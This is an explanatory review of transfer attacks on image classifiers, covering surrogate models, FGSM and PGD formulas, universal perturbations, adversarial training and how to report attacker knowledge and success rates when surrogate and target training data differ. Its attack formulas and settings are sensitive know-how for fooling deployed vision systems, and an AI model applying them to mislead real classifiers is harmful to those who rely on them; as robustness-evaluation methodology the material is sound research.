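# Transfer attacks on image classifiers when the target's training data are unavailable: surrogate data, mismatch and image blending

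## Adversarial images, surrogate models and transfer

A transfer attack tries to make an image classifier, the target, mislabel images without access to its internals. The attacker trains or downloads a second classifier, the surrogate, computes small changes to images that make the surrogate err, and submits the changed images to the target. Some papers call the two models the "victim" and the "substitute". The method works because a change that misleads one neural network often misleads others. How often depends on the two architectures, how the attacker computes the change, and how much the two sets of training data have in common. Published experiments seldom vary the data. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) report in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that most of the attack papers they checked used surrogates and targets trained on overlapping images.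 This overlap helps the attack, and a real attacker can't count on having it.

### Classifiers, loss and the decision boundary

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values x and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network does this by computing a probability for each class and returning the class with the highest probability. The probabilities depend on x and on adjustable numbers called weights (written θ). Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the training images.

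A classifier assigns a label to every possible image, so it divides the space of images into regions. The decision boundary consists of the surfaces where these regions meet. On the boundary, two classes tie for the highest probability, and a tiny change to the image can determine which of the two labels it gets.

Studies in this literature often use two collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, with each picture stored as a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on its 50,000 validation images.

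### Adversarial images and the perturbation budget

An adversarial image is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the classifier assign a given wrong label l to x + r, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They could solve this optimisation problem only approximately, but they found such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied.

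Most later work instead fixes the largest permitted change, the perturbation budget ε, and looks for the change within it that raises the loss most. The budget usually applies to each pixel separately. Digital images store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by at most 8 levels. Some papers instead limit the overall length of the change, the square root of the summed squares, which allows a large change to a few pixels. A budget can be too large to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture uniformly grey.

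### One step and many steps

The simplest way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

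x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In this example, three greyscale pixels have values 120, 250 and 60, and the loss changes by +0.02, +0.001 and −0.03 for each level of added brightness. The signs are +, + and −, so with a budget of 8/255 the pixels would move to 128, 258 and 52. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that implementations clip values back into the valid range, so the second pixel stops at 255. If the gradient stays constant over this distance, the loss rises by 8 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.001 + 8 × 0.03, or about 0.4.

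Changing a few pixels slightly has little effect, but small changes across a whole image add up. If each of the n inputs to a linear model changes by ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays the same. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, an ε of 8/255 shifts the output by about 96 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial images exist mainly because networks behave too much like linear functions of very many inputs.

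Networks are not exactly linear, though, and the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here the projection Π moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted value. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, starting from a random point within the budget. Without the random start, four upward steps would take the first pixel above from 120 to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, and the projection would return it to 128. If the gradient at that pixel had changed sign by then, the fifth step would instead lower it to 126. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step. Papers on transfer often use a similar method, iterated FGSM (I-FGSM), which starts from the unaltered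 image.

Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label t, so the formula uses the loss for t and subtracts the step to reduce that loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the formula in both forms. "Targeted" here refers to the label t, not to the target model.

### From the surrogate to the target

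FGSM and PGD need the gradient, and the gradient needs the weights. An attacker who has the target's weights can run a white-box attack on it directly. In a black-box attack the weights are out of reach, although the attacker may still know other things about the target or be able to send it images and read the answers. A transfer attack gets round the missing gradient by taking one from a surrogate. It has four steps, and the experiments of Jalwana and colleagues happen to include all of them:

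1. The attacker gets data. Jalwana and colleagues wrote a crawler that collected about two million pictures from services such as Flickr and Google, using ImageNet's class names.
2. The attacker trains one or more surrogates. Theirs were standard networks with between 2 and 25 classes, and about 1,000 training images per class.
3. The attacker crafts altered images, using the surrogate's gradients in place of the target's.
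4. The attacker shows the altered images to the target and counts the errors. Their targets were three networks trained on ImageNet itself.

Many published tests skip the first two steps by downloading a surrogate already trained on ImageNet. They test only the third step, where the choice of method matters greatly. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred attacks under common settings, with 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the share of images that each model got wrong when the surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, with a quite different architecture.

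| Untargeted attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Ten steps work much better than one on the surrogate but worse on both other models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the repeated attack exploits details of ResNet-50 that other networks do not share. Momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps, removes some of that detail. OPS, a much stronger recent method, gathers gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image. A low transfer rate under plain I-FGSM is therefore weak evidence that a target is safe.

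Targeted attacks, which must make the model output a chosen label, transfer less well than untargeted attacks, which succeed on any error. In the same benchmark, the untargeted version of L2T, a method that learns which image transformations to apply at each step, fooled VGG-16 on 95.1% of images and ViT on 63.2% after ten steps. The targeted version succeeded on 80.5% and 41.5%, even though it ran for 300 steps.

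### The first observations of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer in the 2013 paper that described adversarial images, and they tested whether it survives a change of training data. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half, and a third network with the same layout as the first network on the other half. They then altered test images until the network under attack misclassified all of them, and ran the other two networks on the altered images.

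At the smallest change that achieved this, few adversarial images transferred between halves, with error rates of 5.1% to 8.2%, against 2.2% to 2.6% for random noise of similar size. Enlarging the changes by roughly two thirds raised the error rates across halves to between 22% and 50%, while those for noise of that size stayed below 3%.

The enlarged changes also make it easier to compare the effects of architecture and training data. Images crafted on the first network fooled the second, which had different layers but the same data, 98% of the time, and the third, which had the same layers but different data, 43% of the time. In this small experiment, changing the data reduced transfer far more than changing the architecture did. The two datasets were random halves of one collection, so they differed much less than an outside attacker's data would differ from the target's. The networks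 were also tiny by later standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to modern classifiers.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that separately trained networks share errors because the success of an adversarial change depends on its direction. On their linear account, any sufficiently large change that points broadly along the target's gradient will work, which is why later work measures the gradient similarity of surrogate and target. They argued that networks trained on different samples of the same data end up with similar directions because each approximates the same underlying linear classifier. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial images lie in improbable pockets scattered densely among ordinary ones, as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that scattered pockets would give no reason for different networks to misclassify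 the same image, still less to assign it the same wrong label.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by crafting images on a deep network and giving them to two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which is much less linear because it responds only near stored points. The researchers conceded that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

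### Universal perturbations and generators

The attacks so far compute a new change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the classifier's label for most images it is added to. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such patterns by going through a sample of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an image's label, they computed the smallest extra change that would push the image across the decision boundary, added it to the pattern, and projected the result back into the budget. With 10,000 sample images and a budget of 10/255, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels on ImageNet's validation set, depending on the network. For one network, a pattern built from only 500 images changed more than 30% of the labels.

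The patterns also transfer between networks. One computed on VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels assigned by each of five other networks. These figures include changes to labels that were already wrong, so they are not quite error rates.

In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) replaced the image-by-image procedure with a generator, a second neural network that outputs the perturbation. To make a universal pattern, they fed the generator one fixed block of random noise, scaled its output down to the budget, added it to training images, clipped the sums to the valid range and passed them to the classifier. They then adjusted the generator's weights to increase the classifier's loss, keeping the classifier's own weights fixed. To tailor the perturbation to each image, they fed the generator the image instead of the noise. At 10/255,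 tailoring raised the share of changed labels from 82.7% to 98.3% on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, but lowered it from 83.7% to 80.8% on VGG-16.

Once trained, a generator can produce perturbations without the classifier. It took 0.28 milliseconds to produce one for Inception-v3. Speed is one reason Jalwana and colleagues chose generators for their transfer experiments. A generator learns only one pattern if its input noise is fixed, but has to learn many if the noise changes each time. In their experiments with the smaller generator, varying the noise increased the drop in the targets' accuracy from 14.33 to 20.51 percentage points. They suspect that a single pattern fits the surrogate too closely.

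### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues added FGSM images, recomputed as the network changed, to the training of an MNIST classifier, and its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That result overstates the protection, because the test used the same attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM images with large perturbations learn to handle that narrow set of changes but remain defenceless against PGD.

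Their own version states the aim as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is to find the worst change δ within the budget, which PGD does approximately. The outer part is ordinary training on the images that PGD returns. The decision boundary must now avoid a small box around each training image, not just the image itself, which requires a more complicated boundary and a larger network. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a white-box PGD attack at 8/255, the adversarially trained version still classified 45.8% correctly.

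Later models do better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has an accuracy of 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks with a budget of 8/255. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. On ImageNet, with a smaller budget of 4/255, the 30 listed models average 73.12% on unaltered images and 46.69% under attack.

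Transfer attacks are weaker than white-box attacks against adversarially trained models, and how much weaker depends on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell only to 86.0% on PGD images crafted on an ordinarily trained copy, but to 64.2% on PGD images crafted on a separate copy that was also adversarially trained. A tester who uses only ordinarily trained surrogates could easily conclude that transfer attacks do not threaten such a network.

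## Stating what the attacker knows and how success is counted

The percentage reported by a transfer test depends heavily on what the tester allowed the attacker. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, for instance, lost far more accuracy when the surrogate was adversarially trained too. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) measures this effect more generally by treating attack and defence as a game. When the attacker could choose a defended surrogate as well as an undefended one, the expected loss of accuracy rose by 12.58 percentage points (3.73-fold) on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 points (2.15-fold) on ImageNet. A tester should therefore write down what the attacker knows and how errors will be counted before running the test.

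### What the attacker may know

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, sorted 164 published attacks by the data and the answers each one requires. Their categories, plus the class shares and the architecture, make five separate items to state:

- Images: the attacker may have pictures unlike the target's training data, pictures that partly overlap with it, or a sample from the same source. Quantity matters too, since a handful of pictures cannot train a useful surrogate.
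- Class list: the attacker may know all, some or none of the labels that the target can return.
- Class shares: the attacker may or may not know what proportion of the training images each class makes up.
- Architecture: the attacker may know the exact network, only its general type, or nothing.
- Answers to queries: the target may return nothing before the final attack, a hard label, scores for the top few classes, or the full soft label.

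Suya and colleagues define overlap by the source of the images, so an attacker with different photographs from the same source as the target's training data has complete overlap. By this definition, the two halves of MNIST that Szegedy and colleagues used overlap completely, although they share no images. The survey classifies attacks that use a downloaded surrogate by the data that trained the surrogate, because the attacker benefits from those data without seeing them.

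Sorting the attacks this way shows a large gap in the literature, since none of the 164 assumes an attacker who has many images with little or no overlap with the target's training data. Suya and colleagues call this perhaps the most relevant practical case, because almost any attacker can gather roughly similar pictures from the web but hardly any can sample a private training set. Later experiments by Jalwana and colleagues, which used two million crawled pictures, help to fill the gap.

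Giving an attacker more information about the target's output does not always make the attack stronger. Suya and colleagues adapted a leading attack to a target that returns its top label with a score, and allowed it 100,000 queries. The adapted attack outperformed the only earlier attack designed for this setting, but usually did worse than SignFlip, a hard-label attack, which uses the label without the score. Tests that give the attacker scores may therefore understate the threat unless they also include the best hard-label attacks.

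Jalwana and colleagues propose the strictest version of the no-query setting, which they call "pure" black-box. The attacker does not know the training data, the number of classes or their names, and may assume only that the target can label the image correctly. Their test does not quite meet this standard, because their crawler searched for ImageNet's class names and so the surrogates learned some classes that the targets also had.

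### The eight DUMB cases

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) turns three of these items into a checklist. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and balance, meaning the share of each class. The surrogate and target can match or differ on each item, which gives eight cases.

| Case | Image source | Architecture | Class shares | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
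| C1 | same | same | same | The attacker has inside information, or both sides use the standard data and network |
| C2 | same | same | different | The target's owner rebalances a standard dataset |
| C3 | same | different | same | The owner picks another network, perhaps to save computing |
| C4 | same | different | different | The owner changes both the network and the balance |
| C5 | different | same | same | Each side collects its own images for a naturally balanced task |
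| C6 | different | same | different | Each side collects its own images, in different proportions |
| C7 | different | different | same | Only the class shares agree |
| C8 | different | different | different | Nothing agrees, the worst case for the attacker |

For simplicity, Alecci and colleagues treat C1 as the white-box case, in which the attacker has the target itself. Their C1 figures therefore give an upper limit for comparison and do not measure transfer. In every other case, the attacker does not know which case applies, so testing a single favourable one gives little information about the risk.

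The cases also need separate reporting because they contain different numbers of surrogate-target pairs. For each task, Alecci and colleagues trained 24 models, from two image sources, three architectures and four sets of class shares. Each surrogate is paired with one target in C1, three in C2, two in C3 and six in C4, and the same numbers again in C5 to C8. C4 and C8 would therefore make up half of a plain average over all pairs.

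The DUMB scheme does not cover knowledge of the class list or queries to the target, so a tester who uses its cases has to state both separately. Each of its three tasks has two classes, such as cats and dogs, which the attacker and the defender both know.

### Shared data and tuning in published tests

Jalwana and colleagues checked 18 attack techniques for overlap between surrogate and target in training images and in class labels. They found shared training images in 16. The other two were the original attack of Szegedy and colleagues and an early attack that trained its own substitute, and in both the surrogate and target still had the same classes. The first of these exceptions is doubtful because its surrogate and target were trained on separate halves of MNIST.

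The audit is small and its newest entries date from 2021, but the much larger survey by Suya and colleagues supports it. They found that the most explored setting without queries was complete overlap, usually with a downloaded surrogate.

Tuning can also leak information about the target. An attack has settings, such as how strongly to rescale the image at each step. Researchers who choose these settings by trying the attack on the target models, and then report success on the same models, have used feedback that a real attacker without queries would lack. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) criticize their field for this in *S4ST*, a paper on targeted transfer attacks. They compared their method with twelve others and marked all twelve as tuned with the help of the target models. Eight of the twelve had also used between 5,000 and 1.2 million images from the dataset used to train the targets.

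To avoid such feedback, Liu and colleagues tuned their attack on the surrogate alone. They altered images, then rotated, rescaled or recoloured them and checked whether the surrogate still gave the chosen wrong label. An image that keeps that label after such changes should depend less on the details of one model. An automatic search tested 100 combinations of settings this way on 50 images. The surrogate-only score tracked success on 14 other networks closely enough for the search to find good settings.

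Liu and colleagues call their attack "data-free" because it needs no further images once the attacker has the surrogate. This deals with only part of the problem of unavailable training data. In the main tests, the surrogate is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and the targets are other ImageNet networks, so their training data overlap completely by the rule of Suya and colleagues.

### When overlap is realistic

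An attacker and a target's owner may well rely on the same public material. Many owners start with a public network, the "backbone", already trained on a large image collection. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on their own images. The private data therefore affect only the last part of training.

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) builds its attacker on this practice.

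The attacker has the public pretrained model and the test images, but not the weights or architecture of the fine-tuned target. The target's owner fine-tuned it on a different dataset. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that having the backbone's weights is as useful to an attacker as knowing everything else about how the owner built the target. If so, keeping the fine-tuning data private protects the target much less than its owner might hope.

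Defences can be public in the same way. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, point out that an owner may hide the exact defence but still use a published type, so an attacker can download an example of that type.

This supports a test in which the surrogate and target start from the same public weights but differ in their later training data. It doesn't justify using shared data by default. A test in which both models learned the same 1,000 ImageNet classes from the same photographs represents an owner who deployed a public classifier unchanged or nearly so. A paper that uses this set-up should state this assumption.

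### Counting errors

Attack success rate and accuracy drop can give quite different numbers for one attack. Suppose that a target labels 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly. The attack makes it mislabel 300 of those 800, and by accident corrects 20 of the 200 that were already wrong. The target now makes 480 errors:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, all images | 480 / 1,000 | 48% |
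| Attack success rate, images first classified correctly | 300 / 800 | 37.5% |
| Accuracy drop | 80% − 52% | 28 points |

An attack that changed nothing would score 20% on the first measure and zero on the other two. This is why evaluators filter out images that the target already misclassifies. The filter is part of the measurement, so the attacker must not see its results.

When a test compares several targets, filtering the images separately for each target means that each is tested on a different set. Wang, Zheng and colleagues instead use 500 images that every surrogate and target classifies correctly. This makes the comparison fair but favours easy images, on which attacks may succeed less often than in practice.

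They also divide the transfer success rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target. In one of their tests, 13.6% of images crafted on an adversarially trained Swin-B network fooled an adversarially trained ViT-B, and 2.2% fooled a ConvNeXt-B. White-box attacks succeeded on 42.0% of images for ViT-B and 14.2% for ConvNeXt-B. The ratios are about 32% and 15%, so much of the sixfold gap in transfer comes from ConvNeXt-B being harder to attack even with white-box access.

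If the surrogate and target have different class lists, the tester must also decide in advance which labels count as a hit. In tests on commercial image-labelling services, Liu and colleagues accepted near-equivalents of the chosen label, such as "ducks" for a goose and "snout" for a hippopotamus on Google's service. To check whether such matches occur without an attack, they ran unaltered images through the same procedure on Baidu's service and got no hits. The check would have been more useful on Google's service, where they had accepted those two matches.

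### Accuracy drop and the number of classes

Accuracy drop is especially misleading when the models have different numbers of classes. If a classifier has k classes, and the test set has equally many images of each, guessing gives an accuracy of 1/k. An attack that reduces a perfect classifier to guessing therefore costs it

100 × (1 − 1/k) percentage points.

A fall from perfect accuracy to random guessing is a drop of 50 points with two classes and 96 points with 25. The attack has destroyed all the useful information in both cases, yet the second drop is almost twice the first. An attack can also push accuracy below chance by steering images to wrong labels, so the drop with two classes can exceed 50 points.

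The accuracy drops reported by Jalwana and colleagues don't support their conclusion that two-class models are inherently more robust. The average drop, which they call a "fooling rate", was 31.05 points for two-class models and 49.91 for 25-class models. But a fall from perfect accuracy to guessing is 50 points with two classes and 96 with 25, so the two-class models fell 62% of the way to guessing and the 25-class models only 52%. Starting from the models' validation accuracy instead of perfect accuracy gives roughly 73% and 64%. These percentages assume equal numbers of test images per class, and they don't prove that two-class models are less robust.

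Attack success rate has the same flaw, since a guessing model gets half of its answers wrong with two classes and 96% wrong with 25. A tester can either compare only models with equal numbers of classes, or report the share of above-chance accuracy that the attack removes:

(clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / (clean accuracy − chance accuracy)

### Budgets and controls

Success rates need to be reported with the perturbation budget. Using undefended ImageNet classifiers and a ResNet-50 surrogate, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that OPS, the strongest attack in their comparison, fooled the other networks on an average of 71.9% of images at 16/255 but only 14.3% at 4/255. Even at 4/255, it fooled the surrogate on 96.4% of images. When the attack had to produce a chosen wrong label, transfer success fell to 11.7% at 16/255 and 0.3% at 4/255.

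They argue that untargeted tests at 16/255 overstate transfer, because a change of that size may simply damage the picture. Their own results show that size alone is not enough and that the direction of the change matters a great deal. Plain PGD at 16/255 fooled the other networks on only 6.2% of images when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but on 78.5% when it was an adversarially trained Swin-B. These rates don't measure whether the Swin-B images still look like their original classes, which a tester can check by showing them to people. An owner who only wants to know how often the classifier will fail would count an error either way.

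Alecci and colleagues searched for the strength at which each attack worked best on the attacker's own model, instead of fixing one budget for all attacks. This search needed no feedback from the target. They required an average structural similarity of at least 0.4 between original and altered images (identical images score 1). The search allowed changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range, or about 76 levels out of 255, so their success rates are not comparable with rates at 8/255 or 16/255.

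Controls show how much of the success comes from the surrogate. The simplest is random noise that moves every pixel up or down by the full budget. If noise causes nearly as many errors as the attack, the surrogate has contributed little. Alecci and colleagues tested six alterations that need no model: blurring, Gaussian noise, conversion to grey, inverted colours, a black square, and scattered black and white dots. They present these alterations as attacks, but the alterations also work as controls. Across the three tasks, the alterations beat the gradient-based and other algorithmic attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons. A control should alter the picture about as much as the attack does, since a large black square can hide the object altogether.

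### Repeats, queries and saved files

Chance affects a result through the choice of test images and through training. Alecci and colleagues used 300 images for each set of altered images, and at that size a measured success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points. With 1,000 images the margin is about 3. Training adds variation because two networks with the same design and data end up with different weights if their random seeds differ, and using more test images does not reduce this variation. Alecci and colleagues trained one model for each combination of task, source, balance and architecture, 72 in all, so a difference between two models may be partly luck. A tester with enough computing time should train several surrogates and targets with different seeds and report the spread in success rates.

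The query total should include every image sent to the target before the final attempt, including those used to label training data, tune settings or choose among candidates. If an attacker makes ten versions of an image, tries them all on the target and reports the one that worked, the attack has used queries even if the method doesn't require any.

The altered images should also be saved as PNG or JPEG files before testing, as Wang and colleagues recommend in the 2026 benchmark that supplied the previous section's comparison of FGSM and OPS. They note that several studies test images with fractional pixel values. A saved file holds whole numbers, and JPEG discards further detail, so saving may remove part of a finely tuned change. Wang and colleagues also recommend naming the version of any downloaded weights, since newer releases of the widely used ResNet networks are more robust than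 older ones.

### Unfair comparisons between attacks

Claims of progress can be unreliable: in the same benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks did worse than methods they should have been compared with. VMI-FGSM, which steadies the gradient by sampling points around the image, had an average success rate of 52.7% across 13 models and defences. Two later gradient methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Some attacks that transform the image before computing the gradient also had an advantage in their original papers because they were compared with gradient methods, which are generally weaker. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks within one group and then testing how well methods from different groups combine.

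Their averages include the surrogate itself as one of the 13 models. Without it, VMI-FGSM's average falls from 52.7% to 48.8%, and plain I-FGSM's from 27.7% to 21.7%.

The choice of targets can reverse the ranking of two attacks. DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image, fooled the vision transformer ViT on 27.5% of images, while TIM, which smooths the gradient to imitate small shifts of the image, fooled it on 15.3%. Against DiffPure, a defence that tries to clean the image before classification, DIM succeeded on 19.9% and TIM on 32.3%.

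Suya and colleagues found another kind of unfair comparison, in which a new attack has information that its rivals lack. In one such case, they gave the weaker rival a surrogate model as well, and the claimed advantage disappeared. They also object to comparing attacks by the number of steps, because a step can take far longer in one attack than in another and an attacker's time is limited. When they gave every attack the same amount of time, some of the faster ones could run more steps and reached higher success rates.

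## Why a surrogate trained on other data transfers less

A transfer attack uses the surrogate's gradient in place of the target's, so it depends on the two gradients pointing in similar directions. A short calculation shows how much the angle between them matters. There are good reasons to believe that different training data widen this angle, but this is still a hypothesis.

### The angle between two gradients

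Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treat the target's loss as a straight line over the short distance that the attack covers. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at an image, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's. A small change δ then raises the target's loss by about δ · g, which is each pixel's change times its gradient entry, summed over the image. If the budget ε limits the overall length of the change, the best step against the surrogate has length ε and points along ĝ. For the target this gives

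rise in loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos(ĝ, g)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient. An attacker with white-box access would step along g itself, for a rise of ε · ‖g‖. The transfer attack therefore achieves a fraction of the white-box effect equal to the cosine, which is the gradient similarity. At 0 the step does nothing to the target, and below 0 it lowers the target's loss.

With a per-pixel budget, the attacker moves every pixel by ε according to the sign of ĝ. Pixels where this sign matches that of the target's gradient raise the target's loss, and the others lower it. If the target is linear with weights of equal size and 60% of the signs match, the attack keeps 60% − 40% = 20% of its white-box effect, so it needs five times the budget for the same effect. If 2/255 is enough with white-box access, the transfer attack needs 10/255. When the weights differ in size, matches on the large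 ones matter more. If the matching 60% of pixels hold 80% of the total absolute weight, the attack keeps 80% − 20% = 60% of its white-box effect.

A transferred step with 20 per cent of the white-box step's effect still shifts the output far more than random noise does. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, the transferred step shifts the output by about 19 times the average weight, compared with 96 times for the white-box step and typically less than 2 times for noise.

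Attacks can transfer between networks whose gradients are nearly at right angles. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measured an average cosine of 0.141 between the gradients of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 trained on the same CIFAR-10 images. PGD images crafted on ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255 still fooled VGG-16 71.4% of the time. One reason is that an image changes label as soon as the loss has risen far enough, so the cosine predicts the rise in loss but not the success rate.

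### Why other data would change the gradient

In their Hypothesis 1, Zhang and colleagues compare two surrogates for a target trained on a distribution D, meaning a source of images and labels with particular frequencies. One surrogate is also trained on D, and the other on a different distribution D′. If D and D′ are far enough apart, the surrogate trained on D′ is likely to have a lower average gradient similarity to the target, measured on images from D. The intuition is that training on the same distribution gives models more similar loss gradients.

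The hypothesis does not specify how different the training data must be to reduce similarity, or how large the reduction is. Zhang and colleagues tested it by altering a single dataset, for instance with Mixup and CutMix, so their evidence does not cover photographs an outsider collected independently.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect this effect. The paper calls any number computed from an image a feature, and calls a feature useful if it correlates with the label. Some useful features are fragile, meaning that a change within the budget can reverse the correlation. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network learns fragile features as well as robust ones. An attack that reverses a fragile feature will also fool any other model that relies on that feature in a similar way.

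In their main experiment, Ilyas et al. slightly changed CIFAR-10 training images until an ordinary classifier assigned each to a wrong class, chosen by a fixed rule, and then relabelled the images with those wrong classes. To a person, every label looks wrong. A new network trained on this set still classified 43.7% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Learning from the visible content would have led it to wrong answers, so it must have learned from the small changes.

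Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on images made this way with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on unaltered test images, the more often attacks crafted on the ResNet-50 transferred to a normally trained network with the same architecture. This result is consistent with the networks sharing fragile features, although five architectures are a small sample.

The argument of Ilyas and colleagues covers independent samples from one distribution, like the two halves of MNIST in the first transfer experiments. If it extends to different datasets, an attack should transfer through fragile features that indicate the same classes in both. For example, a fine texture that separates cats from dogs in both datasets would help the attacker, but a compression pattern that marks cats only in the surrogate's data would not.

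A two-feature example shows how this changes the angle. In a simple model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse, the points in each class follow a normal distribution. If the features vary independently, the best classifier weights each one by the difference between its class averages, divided by its variance. Suppose the weights are 1 and 1 on the target's data. If the second feature has four times the variance in the surrogate's data, the surrogate's weights are 1 and 0.25, and the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors falls from 1 to 0.86. If the second feature instead indicates the opposite class in the surrogate's data, the surrogate's weights are 1 and −1, and the cosine is 0.

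Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*. They suppose that classifiers do well on images that resemble their training data and poorly on others, so an attack should push an image away from the distribution of that data. An attack that uses a surrogate trained on other photographs would then push images away from the surrogate's distribution rather than the target's.

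### Objections and newer theory

Shared features explain the adversarial images that transfer, but not all adversarial images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) examines images built to fool one model without transferring. Applying the random alterations used in the model's training returned about 86% of these images to their correct label. Many such images seem to exploit quirks of one network rather than patterns in the data.

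Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that fragile features are much less useful than they look. These features help networks that learn from labels, but are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by reconstructing hidden parts of a picture. Li and colleagues regard them as shortcuts specific to a method of training. If they are right, a surrogate trained by a different method from the target's could be less similar to the target, even if both learned from the same images.

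Recent work tries to explain the link between data and gradients through superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions therefore overlap, and changing one feature disturbs others. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), correlations in the data determine how the features overlap, which in turn determines which changes fool the network. In synthetic tests, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the feature arrangements in two models became more similar. This would explain why data with different correlations make a worse surrogate, but the evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) shows that making ResNet-18 more robust changes its superposition, but does not show that superposition causes its errors.

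How much transfer drops when the surrogate is trained on different data may also depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compares two attacks on classifiers that detect manipulated media. Shared pretraining and training data mattered more for one attack, and a shared backbone mattered more for the other. The paper suggests that each attack exploits a different kind of similarity between models, but this is a guess because the study did not measure gradients.

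### Lemma 3.1 of Jalwana and colleagues

Jalwana and colleagues state in Lemma 3.1 that two models with different weights learn approximately the same "abstract representation" of a distribution if both label every image from it correctly. Their corollary states that two models trained on partly overlapping sets of classes differ even on the classes they share.

The lemma and corollary are not mathematical results in the usual sense, because Jalwana and colleagues give no proof and do not define the representation or say how to measure whether two representations are approximately equal. The corollary also doesn't follow from the lemma, because even if the same data always produced similar representations, different data might too.

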